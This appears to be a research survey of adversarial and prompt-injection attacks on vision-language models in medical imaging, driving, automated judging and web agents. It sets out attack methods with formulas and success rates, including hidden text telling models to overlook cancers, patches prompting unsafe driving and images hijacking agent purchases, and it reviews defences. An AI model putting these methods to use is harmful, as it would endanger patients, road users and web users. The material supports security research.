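Asking doctors for a diagnosis is a more useful test than asking whether they can see noise. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used an image generator to alter X-rays and mislead classifiers. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images when the classifier chose between two answers, but for only 73.8% when it looked for several diseases. In the other 26.2%, the alteration may have changed the visible signs of disease. If so, the classifier's new answer may have been reasonable for the altered image.

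### Flipping answers without the weights

MedFocusLeak relies on transfer and needs no information from the target model. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes an attack that instead sends the target many slightly different images. The attacker doesn't have the target's weights but can see the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

These scores are enough to estimate a gradient. Let s be the score of the right option minus that of its strongest rival, and let u be a random pattern. The usual estimate of how fast s changes along the pattern is

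(s(x + h·u) − s(x − h·u)) / 2h

where h is a small number. If s is 0.52 with the pattern added and 0.48 with it subtracted, the attacker subtracts a little more of it and tries another pattern. The model's chosen letter is the same in both cases, so an attacker who saw only the letter would learn nothing from these two queries.

An image of 896 × 896 pixels has about 2.4 million colour values, and testing random patterns across all of them would take a huge number of queries. The attack therefore mainly uses smooth, low-frequency patterns. For example, a pattern stretched from a 32 × 32 grid is defined by only 3,072 values. Smooth changes can also look like the effects of ordinary image processing.

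The attack targeted MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and a small general model, Qwen3-VL 4B. It reversed more than 40% of the answers they had first got right on multiple-choice questions about radiology images, tissue samples and electrocardiograms from the MedXpertQA benchmark. Google pre-trained the encoder of the multimodal MedGemma models on chest X-rays, skin and eye images and tissue slides, according to its *MedGemma 1 model card*, but this specialised training did not prevent the attack.

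Some of the reversed answers may have been lucky guesses. A thread on a developers' forum, *Fine-tune our first 2B medical VLM on a single MacBook M4*, gives MedGemma 4B a score of 18.8% on the benchmark's image questions, while guessing among five options would give 20%. If this informal figure is right, many of the "initially correct" answers rested on little visual evidence, and a small disturbance could easily change them. Testing random smooth noise of the same strength would give a fair baseline for the 40%.

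The result shows that keeping a model's weights secret isn't enough to protect it if its interface returns token scores, but a doctor's chat window usually shows only text. The test also limited answers to a few letters, so it didn't measure how easily the same method could change a written report.

### One scan, many questions

Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, designed an attack to work across questions. They replaced the written question with adjustable text vectors, c, and set up a contest between the two inputs:

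max over δ, min over c, of J(x + δ, c)

The attack optimises the perturbation δ to raise the error J, while adjusting the text vectors to lower it. An image that still causes errors with the text vectors least favourable to the attack should also cause them with ordinary questions. The optimisation needs gradients from a model, so it poses a different threat from an attack through a public interface.

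The attack changes an image's frequencies, the broad and fine wave patterns that add up to form it. Changing one frequency alters pixels across the whole scan instead of confining the noise to ten patches. Hanif had already used frequency changes to mislead software that outlines structures in three-dimensional scans in his doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025).

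The attack had an average success rate of 67% across three medical VLMs and four sets of questions, compared with 62% for the baseline method. The baseline already worked well across different questions, so the contest with the text vectors added only a little. These rates are hard to interpret without the models' error rates on unaltered scans, which can be high.

### When the scan is unusual and nobody altered it

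*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors with 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The rare cases included extra fingers, a heart on the right side of the body and a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys are visible. The table shows pooled results for three medical students and individual results for six of the 25 models.

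| | Correct, typical anatomy | Correct, rare anatomy | Textbook answer despite rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78.0% | 25.9% | 66.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

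Average accuracy across all 25 models fell from 71% to 28%. The students' accuracy also fell on the rare images, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 36 for GPT-5. In nearly nine in ten of its errors on rare anatomy, GPT-5 gave the textbook answer, such as two separate kidneys.

MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B share an architecture, so comparing them gives some idea of what medical training does. MedGemma was 26 percentage points more accurate than Gemma on typical anatomy and 4 points less accurate on rare anatomy. Its training may have taught it more about what a normal body looks like than about how to check the image it is given.

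Other remedies did little. Telling the models that the image might show rare anatomy improved seven of eight by 4 to 14 percentage points and made one worse by 6. Changing how much three leading models reasoned altered their accuracy on rare cases by 1 to 4 points. When the leading models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare images. These models date from 2025, but newer ones tested in MedVIGIL also often answered when the evidence was missing.

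In a small follow-up test with questions about treatment, three models showed the opposite pattern and did better on rare anatomy. They tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for the rare cases and wrong for the typical ones. A model can therefore make the right clinical decision without recognising what is in the scan, and its answer might stay the same under attack for the same reason.

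Reliance on expectations could also explain why the brain MRI report changed from a possible tumour to a normal brain, if the perturbation only destroyed visual evidence. This explanation is less likely when a model reports a disease or an unusual organ in a normal scan, because neither is the usual answer.

To distinguish the loss of real evidence from the addition of false evidence, researchers could alter both images in each of Mayer and colleagues' pairs and use random noise of the same strength as a control. If the attack made models report two kidneys in patients with one, the loss of evidence might be enough to explain the error. If it also made them report a single fused kidney in patients with two, and random noise did not, the attack would be adding false evidence.

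## What happens when text is hidden in a medical image?

An attacker can also write words into a scan, such as a false finding or an order to ignore a tumour. Medical researchers usually call this prompt injection. The attacker uses an image editor instead of PGD and doesn't need the model's weights or a surrogate model, because any model that reads English can read the words.

### Words as evidence or as instructions

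When an attacker adds text to a medical image, the encoder can accurately represent the picture, because the words are in it. The model makes its mistake afterwards, when it treats those words as evidence about the patient or as an instruction from the user. In a gradient-based attack, by contrast, the altered pixels cause the encoder itself to misrepresent the picture.

Most current models read such text well. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), most of the models tested detected instructions laid over an image more than 80% of the time. Models that can't read text in images are harder to mislead this way. *MediConfusion* (2024) describes a medical image with the right answer written on it. Several general models used the hint, but none of the medical ones did, probably because their developers hadn't trained them to read such text.

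Trusting a label isn't unreasonable in itself. Suppose a picture makes melanoma 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model has learned that labels on medical images are right 95% of the time. A label for a harmless mole then divides the odds by 19:

1.5 / 19 ≈ 0.08

The label lowers the probability of melanoma to 7%. If the picture had made melanoma 99% likely, the label would have lowered the probability only to 84%. Trusting the label in this way becomes dangerous when anyone could have added the text.

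Models can give text too much weight even when it isn't hidden. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped to between 17% and 34%, worse than guessing, when radiographs came with the clinical history of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the point where words from an image enter the decoder. They compared photographs containing text with copies from which they had erased it, and found the main directions, pc₁ … pcₙ, in which the residual stream differed. They then removed these directions:

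h′ = h − Σ (h · pcᵢ) pcᵢ

In Qwen3-VL-4B, doing this at layer 18 of 36 lowered accuracy on questions about text by 70 percentage points. Removing five directions at layers 17 to 19 raised its accuracy at counting objects from 91.4% to 95.7% and only slightly lowered its accuracy on spatial questions, from 81.5% to 79.5%. This model therefore seems to process written words fairly separately from the rest of the image. In InternVL3.5-4B, the most sensitive point was layer 2, and removing the text there also cut accuracy on spatial questions from 69% to 25%. Steinberg and Gal did not test whether removing these directions stops an attack.

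Injected words can also shift an encoder's summary of the whole picture. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, studied a dermatology system in which an encoder called BiomedCLIP finds similar past cases and a VLM then makes the diagnosis. They measured whether injected text moved the encoder's output towards the text's meaning:

capture = cos(Δe, g(p)) − average of cos(Δe, g(c)) over control phrases c

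Here Δe is the change in the image's vector, g(p) is the vector for the injected phrase, and g(c) is the vector for an unrelated phrase of similar length. Capture was 0.37 for injected diagnoses and 0.04 for a neutral overlay of the same size. It was 0.02 for blur and compression, although these moved the encoder's output nearly as far.

The letters had to be about 6 to 10 pixels high at the encoder's input to have this effect. Cropping the photograph to the lesion before shrinking it, an ordinary preparation step, can make hidden text large enough to read. In one example, the letters were 9.1 pixels high with cropping and 2.6 pixels high without it. Cropping first also raised how often the retrieved cases and the VLM both pointed to the same wrong diagnosis, from 35% to 55%.

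### The first measurement

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure the effect on medical images, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They used CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides, all showing confirmed cancers. They injected an instruction to overlook the cancer, placing it in the user's message, in the image or in an earlier image in the same chat. The table shows the share of answers that missed the cancer, with all three placements combined.

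| Model | Without injected text | With injected text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |

The study covered 594 attacks but only 18 patients, three for each type of image, so each picture appeared 33 times on average. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. The physician who scored the answers counted a response as harmless if the model mentioned that it was ignoring findings as instructed, so the rates leave out some cases in which the model followed the hidden instructions.

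Some of the text was low-contrast and hard to see, with letters 17 levels out of 255 brighter than the black background. That is close to the 16/255 limit used in many pixel attacks. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers with this text as with plainly visible text. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% with visible text to 14% with low-contrast text. This is lower than its 35% on unaltered images, which shows how much chance can affect such a small sample. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a general trade-off for attackers, in which blending text into the picture hides it from people but also makes it harder for the model to read.

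### Brain scans and skin lesions

In a larger study, *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether brain MRI scans showed a tumour, using 600 scans and 27,000 model calls. OCR, or optical character recognition, means reading text from images. When a visible radiology report was added to the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy scan, so their specificity, the share of healthy scans a model recognises as healthy, fell to zero.

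Attacks using text that human reviewers could not perceive succeeded in a median of 57% of cases. Without an attack, the median model already reported a tumour in 41% of healthy scans, an error rate too high for clinical use. The hidden text raised this to 84%.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The models were right 58% to 62% of the time on the original images. When the researchers added a single word naming the opposite diagnosis, either in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata, accuracy fell to 2% or less.

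Asking again didn't expose the error, because the models repeated the same wrong answer in 98% to 100% of cases. Their average stated confidence also stayed at or above its original level. This was a worst case because the attacker knew the right diagnosis. The models' accuracy was also so close to the 50% expected from guessing that they had little visual evidence to weigh against the hidden word.

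### Warning the model

One defence is to tell the model not to trust text in the image. In the study by Akbasli and colleagues, this warning reduced the hidden text's median success rate from 57% to 44% and the false-positive rate from 84% to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan.

In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues tried a more general prompt that reminded the model to follow the highest ethical standards. The attack's success rate (the share of answers that reported no disease) fell from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other three models did not improve significantly.

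Telling models to ignore labels on tissue slides barely helped. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) added handwriting-style labels or the logos of invented cancer centres to slide images. When these additions were misleading, the instruction raised accuracy from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o stayed at zero. When the additions pointed to the right answer, all three models were still right at least 93% of the time despite the instruction, so they evidently kept using them. The researchers suggest that a label on a slide looks normal, whereas an order to ignore a visible cancer may seem suspicious.

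The problem persists in newer models. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested warning prompts and several ways of processing the image as defences on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No single defence brought the success rate of the paper's non-medical attack close to zero on all three models.

### False status messages in surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 100 short video clips and eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding, polyps or a needle left in the patient. In one version, they added a box in the corner of the video that looked like a status message from detection software and gave a false result. In another, they didn't change the video but put a false statement in the user's message. The table shows average accuracy.

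| Model | No attack | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% | 21% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% | 21% |

Text in only the last frame of a 750-frame clip (30 seconds at 25 frames per second) lowered the accuracy of o4-mini-high by 26 percentage points. The models may analyse only a sample of the frames, which would give a single frame more weight.

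The attack also worked when the message claimed bleeding in clips that showed none, cutting Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. A less conspicuous message, made to look like a readout from surgical equipment, misled o4-mini-high about real bleeding as often as the standard box did, but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. With the false message on screen throughout, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The test used only ten clips, with three runs each, so the drop for o4-mini-high was four answers out of thirty. When there was no attack, o4-mini-high was also less accurate with these steps, at 73% instead of 80%. The prompt included worked examples of visual reasoning, which may have helped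 Qwen2.5-VL as much as the steps did.

### Does the text corrupt perception?

When the image contained injected text, the models often misjudged the flow and quantity of blood before reaching the wrong verdict. The accuracy of o4-mini-high was 37% on both flow and the verdict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the injected text corrupts perception and doesn't just override the final decision.

However, the model receives the whole video, including the false message, before it writes its first step. It could take its verdict from the message and then write a description to fit, since a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. Either way, the false steps would come before the false verdict, so their order doesn't show which explanation is right.

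The pattern of errors fits the second explanation at least as well. Under attack, Qwen2.5-VL judged colour correctly in 87% of its answers, but flow in only 57%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that text overrides moving features more easily than static ones. But red tissue is compatible with a report of no bleeding, while flowing blood is not. A model that matched its description to the message would therefore have to misreport the flow but not the colour.

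Text in the user's message provides stronger evidence, because it reduced accuracy about as much as text shown throughout the clip without altering the video. The wording of the two attacks differed somewhat, but the similar losses suggest that an attack can reduce accuracy without damaging the encoder's output. The results of Güler and colleagues also suggest this, because a word in the file's metadata did as much harm as one in the picture. The encoder processes pixels, so the metadata probably reached the model as text, though nobody outside the companies knows how their chat interfaces handle it.

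Güler and colleagues also asked for seven other facts, including the patient's age, the lesion's size and its place on the body. Only accuracy on size changed significantly, falling from 60.5% to 53.2%. This seems to be only weak evidence against a general failure of perception, because size is one of the few facts on the list that can be judged from a picture of a mole, while several others, such as family history, can't be.

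The best evidence for corrupted perception comes from Paul and colleagues, who found that injected text moved the output of an encoder, BiomedCLIP, towards the text's meaning. But BiomedCLIP summarises a picture in a single vector, which should move this way because the text is now part of the picture. The vector may still represent the lesion correctly. BiomedCLIP was also the retrieval tool's encoder, not the VLM's own.

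The evidence mostly favours the explanation that the models fit their descriptions to the words. Researchers could test this on an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL by keeping the visual tokens for the message box and replacing all the others with those from the clean video. If the model still reported no bleeding, the words alone would be enough to cause the error. If it reported the bleeding again, the message must have changed how the encoder represented the rest of the scene.

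### How a tampered image could reach a clinical model

Hospitals store and share scans through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which connects the scanners to a central server and to doctors' computers. *Medical Device Image* (2019), a briefing by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists the places where an attacker could alter images: the scanner's workstation, the server, the computers used for viewing, the web server and the connections between them.

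In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) demonstrated one of these routes in a working hospital. In a covert security test, they connected a device to a CT scanner, then intercepted and altered its scans. Their software added lung tumours or removed them, and three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an added tumour. An attacker with the same access could insert words instead, which takes much less skill and could mislead the model without changing what the radiologist sees.

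Some medical imaging systems can be reached from the internet. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that DICOM, the standard protocol for exchanging medical images, assumes a trusted network. The company analysed November and December 2025 data on exposed DICOM servers from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to HIPAA Journal, only 0.14% of the servers used TLS encryption, which protects data in transit, and 99.56% accepted connections without checking that the source was trusted. Rapid7, another security company, found more than 30 exposed healthcare systems in the UK, but notes that a system that responds doesn't necessarily give full access to its images.

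An attacker may not need to enter the hospital's network. Clusmann and colleagues note that scans often arrive from outside radiologists on unprotected CDs or DVDs, and that a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor sends to an external model. In surgery, the weak point would be the connection between the camera system and the model. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that imported clinical notes and outside documents can carry instructions to any model that reads the patient's record.

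Possible attackers include criminals seeking a ransom, hospital insiders and hostile states. Patients could also tamper with their own scans. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of someone who fakes an injury to claim insurance money. To carry out the fraud by hiding text in the scan, that person would need only the image file and an insurer or clinic that relies on a VLM to read it.

None of these researchers report a malicious text-in-image attack on a real patient's scan. In December 2024, Clusmann and colleagues called deliberate attacks hypothetical because no VLM was licensed as a medical device. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found little evidence about how common or harmful such attacks are in practice.

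Accidental injections are more likely, because clinics routinely add text to images. At five German pathology institutes, an average of 18.1% of slides had pen marks, and about two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text, so roughly one slide in eight could give a model a written hint. Screenshots from teaching files and labels added when a PACS exports an image could have the same effect. Most such labels are presumably correct, so a model tested on labelled images can appear to diagnose well when it is only reading the answer.

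## What happens in driving, web agents and automated judging?

A doctor can compare a scan with the model's answer, but in a car, a web browser or an automated evaluation, software may act on the answer before anyone looks at the image. The harm then depends on how many later steps rely on the model's first reading of the image and on whether anything checks that reading.

### Driving in simulation

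Driving VLMs use camera images to describe the scene, recommend a manoeuvre or plan the car's path. An attacker can alter the images digitally, which requires access to the camera feed, or place something in the camera's view.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put printable patches on advertising panels in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their program tried small random changes to each patch and used the model's answers to find changes that moved its output closer to a target sentence. This took about 6,000 queries per patch. The program queried a driving model called Dolphins, so the results for the other two models, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, seem to depend on transfer, where a patch made using one model also affects another.

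In one scene, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a metre-square patch in a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make the model recommend that a car travelling at 85 km/h turn right, towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with a patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The study counted recommendations rather than crashes, and it reports no control with a random pattern or an ordinary advertisement.

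With the patch, Dolphins wrote false but normal-sounding descriptions such as "The road ahead is clear". It mentioned the pedestrian in 21.2% of frames, down from 92.3% without the patch. LeapVAD, which has a module for identifying critical objects, still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. The mentions were found by keyword search, though, so "no pedestrian is crossing" would also count.

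In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a model called LMDrive steer a simulated car, so each wrong action changed the next camera images. They altered the camera images every 50 frames, by up to a tenth of the pixel range. The driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 49.3 to 40.0. In one run, the car left a straight road and hit a fence.

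Success rates for scene descriptions are harder to interpret. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered real driving videos using another model as a surrogate. On 1,000 videos, they report success rates of 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, 71% for Video-LLaVA and 46.2% for Dolphins. They judged success by word overlap:

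overlap = words in both descriptions / distinct words in either

The success rates don't show how many of the new descriptions contained a dangerous error, because word overlap is an unreliable measure of whether two descriptions mean the same thing. "The car ahead is stopping" and "the vehicle in front brakes" have the same meaning but share only one of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.11. The overlap is higher, at 0.6, between "the pedestrian is crossing" and "no pedestrian is crossing", which contradict each other.

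### Printed patches and signs

Wang and colleagues also tested printed patches on two small robot cars. Dolphins processed the camera image and issued commands such as "Keep going straight", which a language model turned into wheel speeds and steering angles. The patches were on a stop sign and on another robot car blocking the way. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs on a model track without a collision when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 when there were. This is the clearest evidence here that a patch can cause a physical collision, but again there was no control with a random pattern.

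A sign with readable words can have the same effect without hiding the danger. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) photographed a robot car blocking a hallway and asked VLMs whether their own robot should move. GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for the open model InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%.

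One of GPT-4o's answers mentioned that the robot could collide with something, but gave more weight to the sign "PROCEED ONWARD", which it interpreted as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Colour also affected the results, as a sign saying "Proceed" in a street scene failed in one colour scheme and worked in another.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a texture that covers a whole vehicle and makes several driving models issue wrong commands. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of a real 35 mph speed-limit sign with two printed bars on it. Four ordinary image classifiers were given photographs of the sign from four distances and read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car travelling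 at 35 mph covers in 0.3 seconds.

These physical tests used small robots and still photographs. They don't measure how often an attack would work on a full-sized car in traffic.

### Do other sensors correct the error?

Attackers can also mislead a vehicle's camera with light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a review of vehicle vision, describes an attack in which a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Another attack uses flickering LEDs to put stripes in the camera image that people at the scene can't see. A third uses patches that become active only when a car's headlights shine on them.

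Many vehicles have other sensors besides cameras. According to the review, Waymo's recent system combines 13 cameras with six radar units and four LiDAR units, which measure distance with laser pulses. Tesla's system has no LiDAR. LiDAR could detect a pedestrian that the VLM had missed, but measuring distances wouldn't reveal the number printed on a flat sign.

The benefit of a second sensor also depends on when the system combines the data. Gupta and Passerone explain that if the system merges camera and LiDAR data before interpreting either, an error from one can spread into the shared representation. If it first makes a separate list of objects from each sensor, it can compare the lists. An attacker can still try to deceive both sensors in ways that agree, and the review describes an attack that adds false LiDAR points chosen to match the camera data.

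The driving tests don't show a second sensor correcting a VLM. Fernandez and colleagues chose models that use only cameras. The robot cars carried radar, but their driving commands came from the VLM. LMDrive uses LiDAR, but it still lost about a fifth of its driving score when only the camera images changed. No comparison run left out the LiDAR, so we can't tell how much worse the score would have been without it.

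### Hiding an object without leaving a gap

An attacker who wants a model to overlook a pedestrian could suppress the visual tokens for that part of the image, but the model may then invent something to put there. Guesmi and Shafique (2026) argue in *Do Not Leave a Gap* that suppression leaves a gap in the visual representation, which the decoder fills with whatever usually appears in such a scene.

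Their method makes the object's tokens resemble the background instead. Suppose the attacker wants to hide a person on a beach. The attacker marks the person with a box and uses the encoder's gradients to find a perturbation that minimises

L = a · L_stat + b · L_mix + c · L_keep + d · L_smooth

The letters a to d are weights, and the first three terms are summed over several encoder layers:

- L_stat is the difference between the tokens inside the box and those outside it, in their average and their spread.
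- L_mix is the distance between each token in the box and a weighted mixture of background tokens, such as 70% sand and 30% sea.
- L_keep is the change in the background tokens from the original image.
- L_smooth discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

A person looking at the picture can still see the swimmer, but the encoder's description of that area now resembles sand and sea.

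Guesmi and Shafique report that the method preserved up to 86% of the other objects in the model's captions and reduced the rate of invented objects by up to a factor of three compared with suppressing attention. The preservation formula also counts the hidden object, so if the original caption has seven objects, even a perfect attack would score only 6/7, or 86%. The drop in invented objects may come partly from L_keep, which directly protects the rest of the scene, rather than from closing the gap.

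Concealment counts as successful if the caption no longer mentions the object. This is a weaker result than making the model answer that the object is absent, because a caption can omit an object that the model would identify if asked.

An omission in a fluent answer is harder to notice than garbled text. When the text breaks down, as it often did in the Adversarial Confusion Attack, the reader can see that something is wrong without checking the image. An invented dog on the beach at least gives the reader something to look for. A caption that describes only sand and sea would fit many beaches, so the reader can find the error only by looking at the picture or already knowing that a person was there. The same is true of "The road ahead is clear", which is also consistent with the recommendation to accelerate.

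### Raising a judge's score

Developers use VLMs as automated judges to score pictures from image generators and to check them for unsafe content. Whoever submits a picture controls every pixel and often knows the scoring questions, because developers publish them. An attacker can therefore alter a picture to rank higher on a leaderboard or pass a safety filter.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on automated judges with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using 750 generated pictures, each paired with the text it was supposed to match. Some judges score a picture by the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a question such as "Does this figure show a red bicycle?" Others average the answers to many detailed questions or ask the model for a rating.

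To work on all of them, the attack maximises

J = average of log p("Yes" | x + δ, q) − λ · average of ‖h − μ‖²

The first average is over questions q about details of the text. The second is over several scoring methods, and λ sets its weight. There, h is the model's internal vector just before it gives a score, and μ is the average of h over unattacked pictures that scored highly. The attack needs gradients from the judge or from a surrogate.

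The table shows average scores out of 100, before and after the attack, for one example of each type of judge.

| How the judge scores | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" to one question | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
| Answers to several detailed questions | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| Direct rating | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |

Across the study's six scoring methods, the average gain was 10.6 points for LLaVA and 12.0 for Qwen. Random noise never changed a score by more than 0.8 points, so the gains come from the direction of the changes, not their size. LLaVA's ratings hardly changed, perhaps because they were already high and varied little.

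A ten-point gain could reorder a leaderboard where the top generators are a few points apart. But many of these pictures already matched their text, so the average gain doesn't measure how often a bad picture would beat a good one. The attack also inflated scores on safety tests, where a wrong score has a more direct effect, as in the moderation tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Changing what a web agent buys

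A web agent carries out tasks in a browser. It gives a VLM a screenshot and a list of labelled page elements, and the VLM replies with a command such as "Click [21]". Ordinary code extracts the command, finds the element with that label and clicks it. The VLM then receives the next page.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a single picture on a web page, such as a product thumbnail or a tutor's profile photo, to try to make the agent choose that listing. The alteration was at most 16/255, and the attacker couldn't change the user's request, the website's code or the other pictures.

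The main difficulty is that a product may be labelled 3 on one visit and 7 on the next, so an attack that always produces "Click [3]" will often select something else. Han and colleagues therefore optimised the picture on many versions of the page, with different positions and neighbours, using the product's label in each version as the target. They also analysed the agent's code to find which words of the reply determine the click, and targeted only those. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

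The test included only tasks in which the agent chose a different listing when there was no attack, and an attack succeeded only if the agent clicked the attacker's listing. The best earlier attack succeeded in 17.4% of these tasks. The agents seldom chose the altered listing when it was irrelevant to the request (1.8% to 3.0% of cases), so a user would see few odd clicks.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that some studies count a first click as success, while others require the agent to complete the attacker's whole objective. Han and colleagues measured both for the agent SeeAct on 1,710 tasks across 13 public websites. SeeAct clicked the attacker's listing in 90.0% of tasks and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. The researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser, so nobody else saw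 the replacement.

An attacker needs the weights of the agent's model to get these results, and the researchers tested fairly old open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. When they tried the pictures on models with a different architecture, the success rate fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%. But they optimised each picture on only one model, and attacks on commercial models worked far better when several surrogate models were used.

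### How far the first error carries

An automated judge reads the picture and gives a score, with few or no steps in between. Asking it several questions is a weak check because every answer depends on the same altered image. Even when LLaVA and Qwen judged pictures by averaging their answers to many detailed questions, they scored the altered pictures 9 to 14 points higher than the originals.

A driving model's errors can persist even as it receives new images, because the patch stays in view. Fernandez and colleagues analysed frames half a second apart, with 8 to 12 frames per approach. The model failed on five frames in a row in 80% of approaches for Dolphins and 100% for LeapVAD. If each frame had failed independently 75% of the time, this would have happened in about 53% of ten-frame approaches. Five frames cover at least two seconds, in which a car at 85 km/h travels 47 metres. Software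 that requires a few frames to agree would therefore still accept many of the errors.

Several of a web agent's later steps depend on its first choice, which it rarely reconsiders. SeeAct completed about 97% of the tasks in which it had clicked the attacker's listing. Most of the rest failed because of loading errors, pop-ups or login pages, not because the agent changed course. A separate program that screened each proposed action for risk didn't lower the attack's success rate, since buying one suitable carpet looks no riskier than buying another. Asking the user to confirm the purchase might not help either, because the user would see an ordinary product that may well fit the request.

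## Which defences work, and how far?

A program that screens a web agent's actions can intervene only after the model has misread the image. Most defences act earlier, on the image file, the vision encoder or the question. Their published results vary greatly, partly because researchers test them against attackers of very different strength.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

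A defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the encoder receives the image. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD makes no progress and the defence appears to work. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing gradients and keep it when computing the model's output. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformations (EOT).

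*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is fully specified and uses that knowledge. It also suggests running many attacks and counting the best result for each image. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, the model's accuracy averaged over the two attacks is 50%, but an attacker who can try both always succeeds.

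A perturbation is closely fitted to one model's gradients, and almost any change to the image or the model disturbs that fit. A defence can therefore work well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, without removing the weakness. For example, the check on a robot's written plans went from almost perfect to no better than chance once the attacker knew about it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat a specific defence, should almost always do substantially more damage than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the attack is probably poorly suited to that defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that many academic evaluations still used attacks that don't adapt.

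### Signed images

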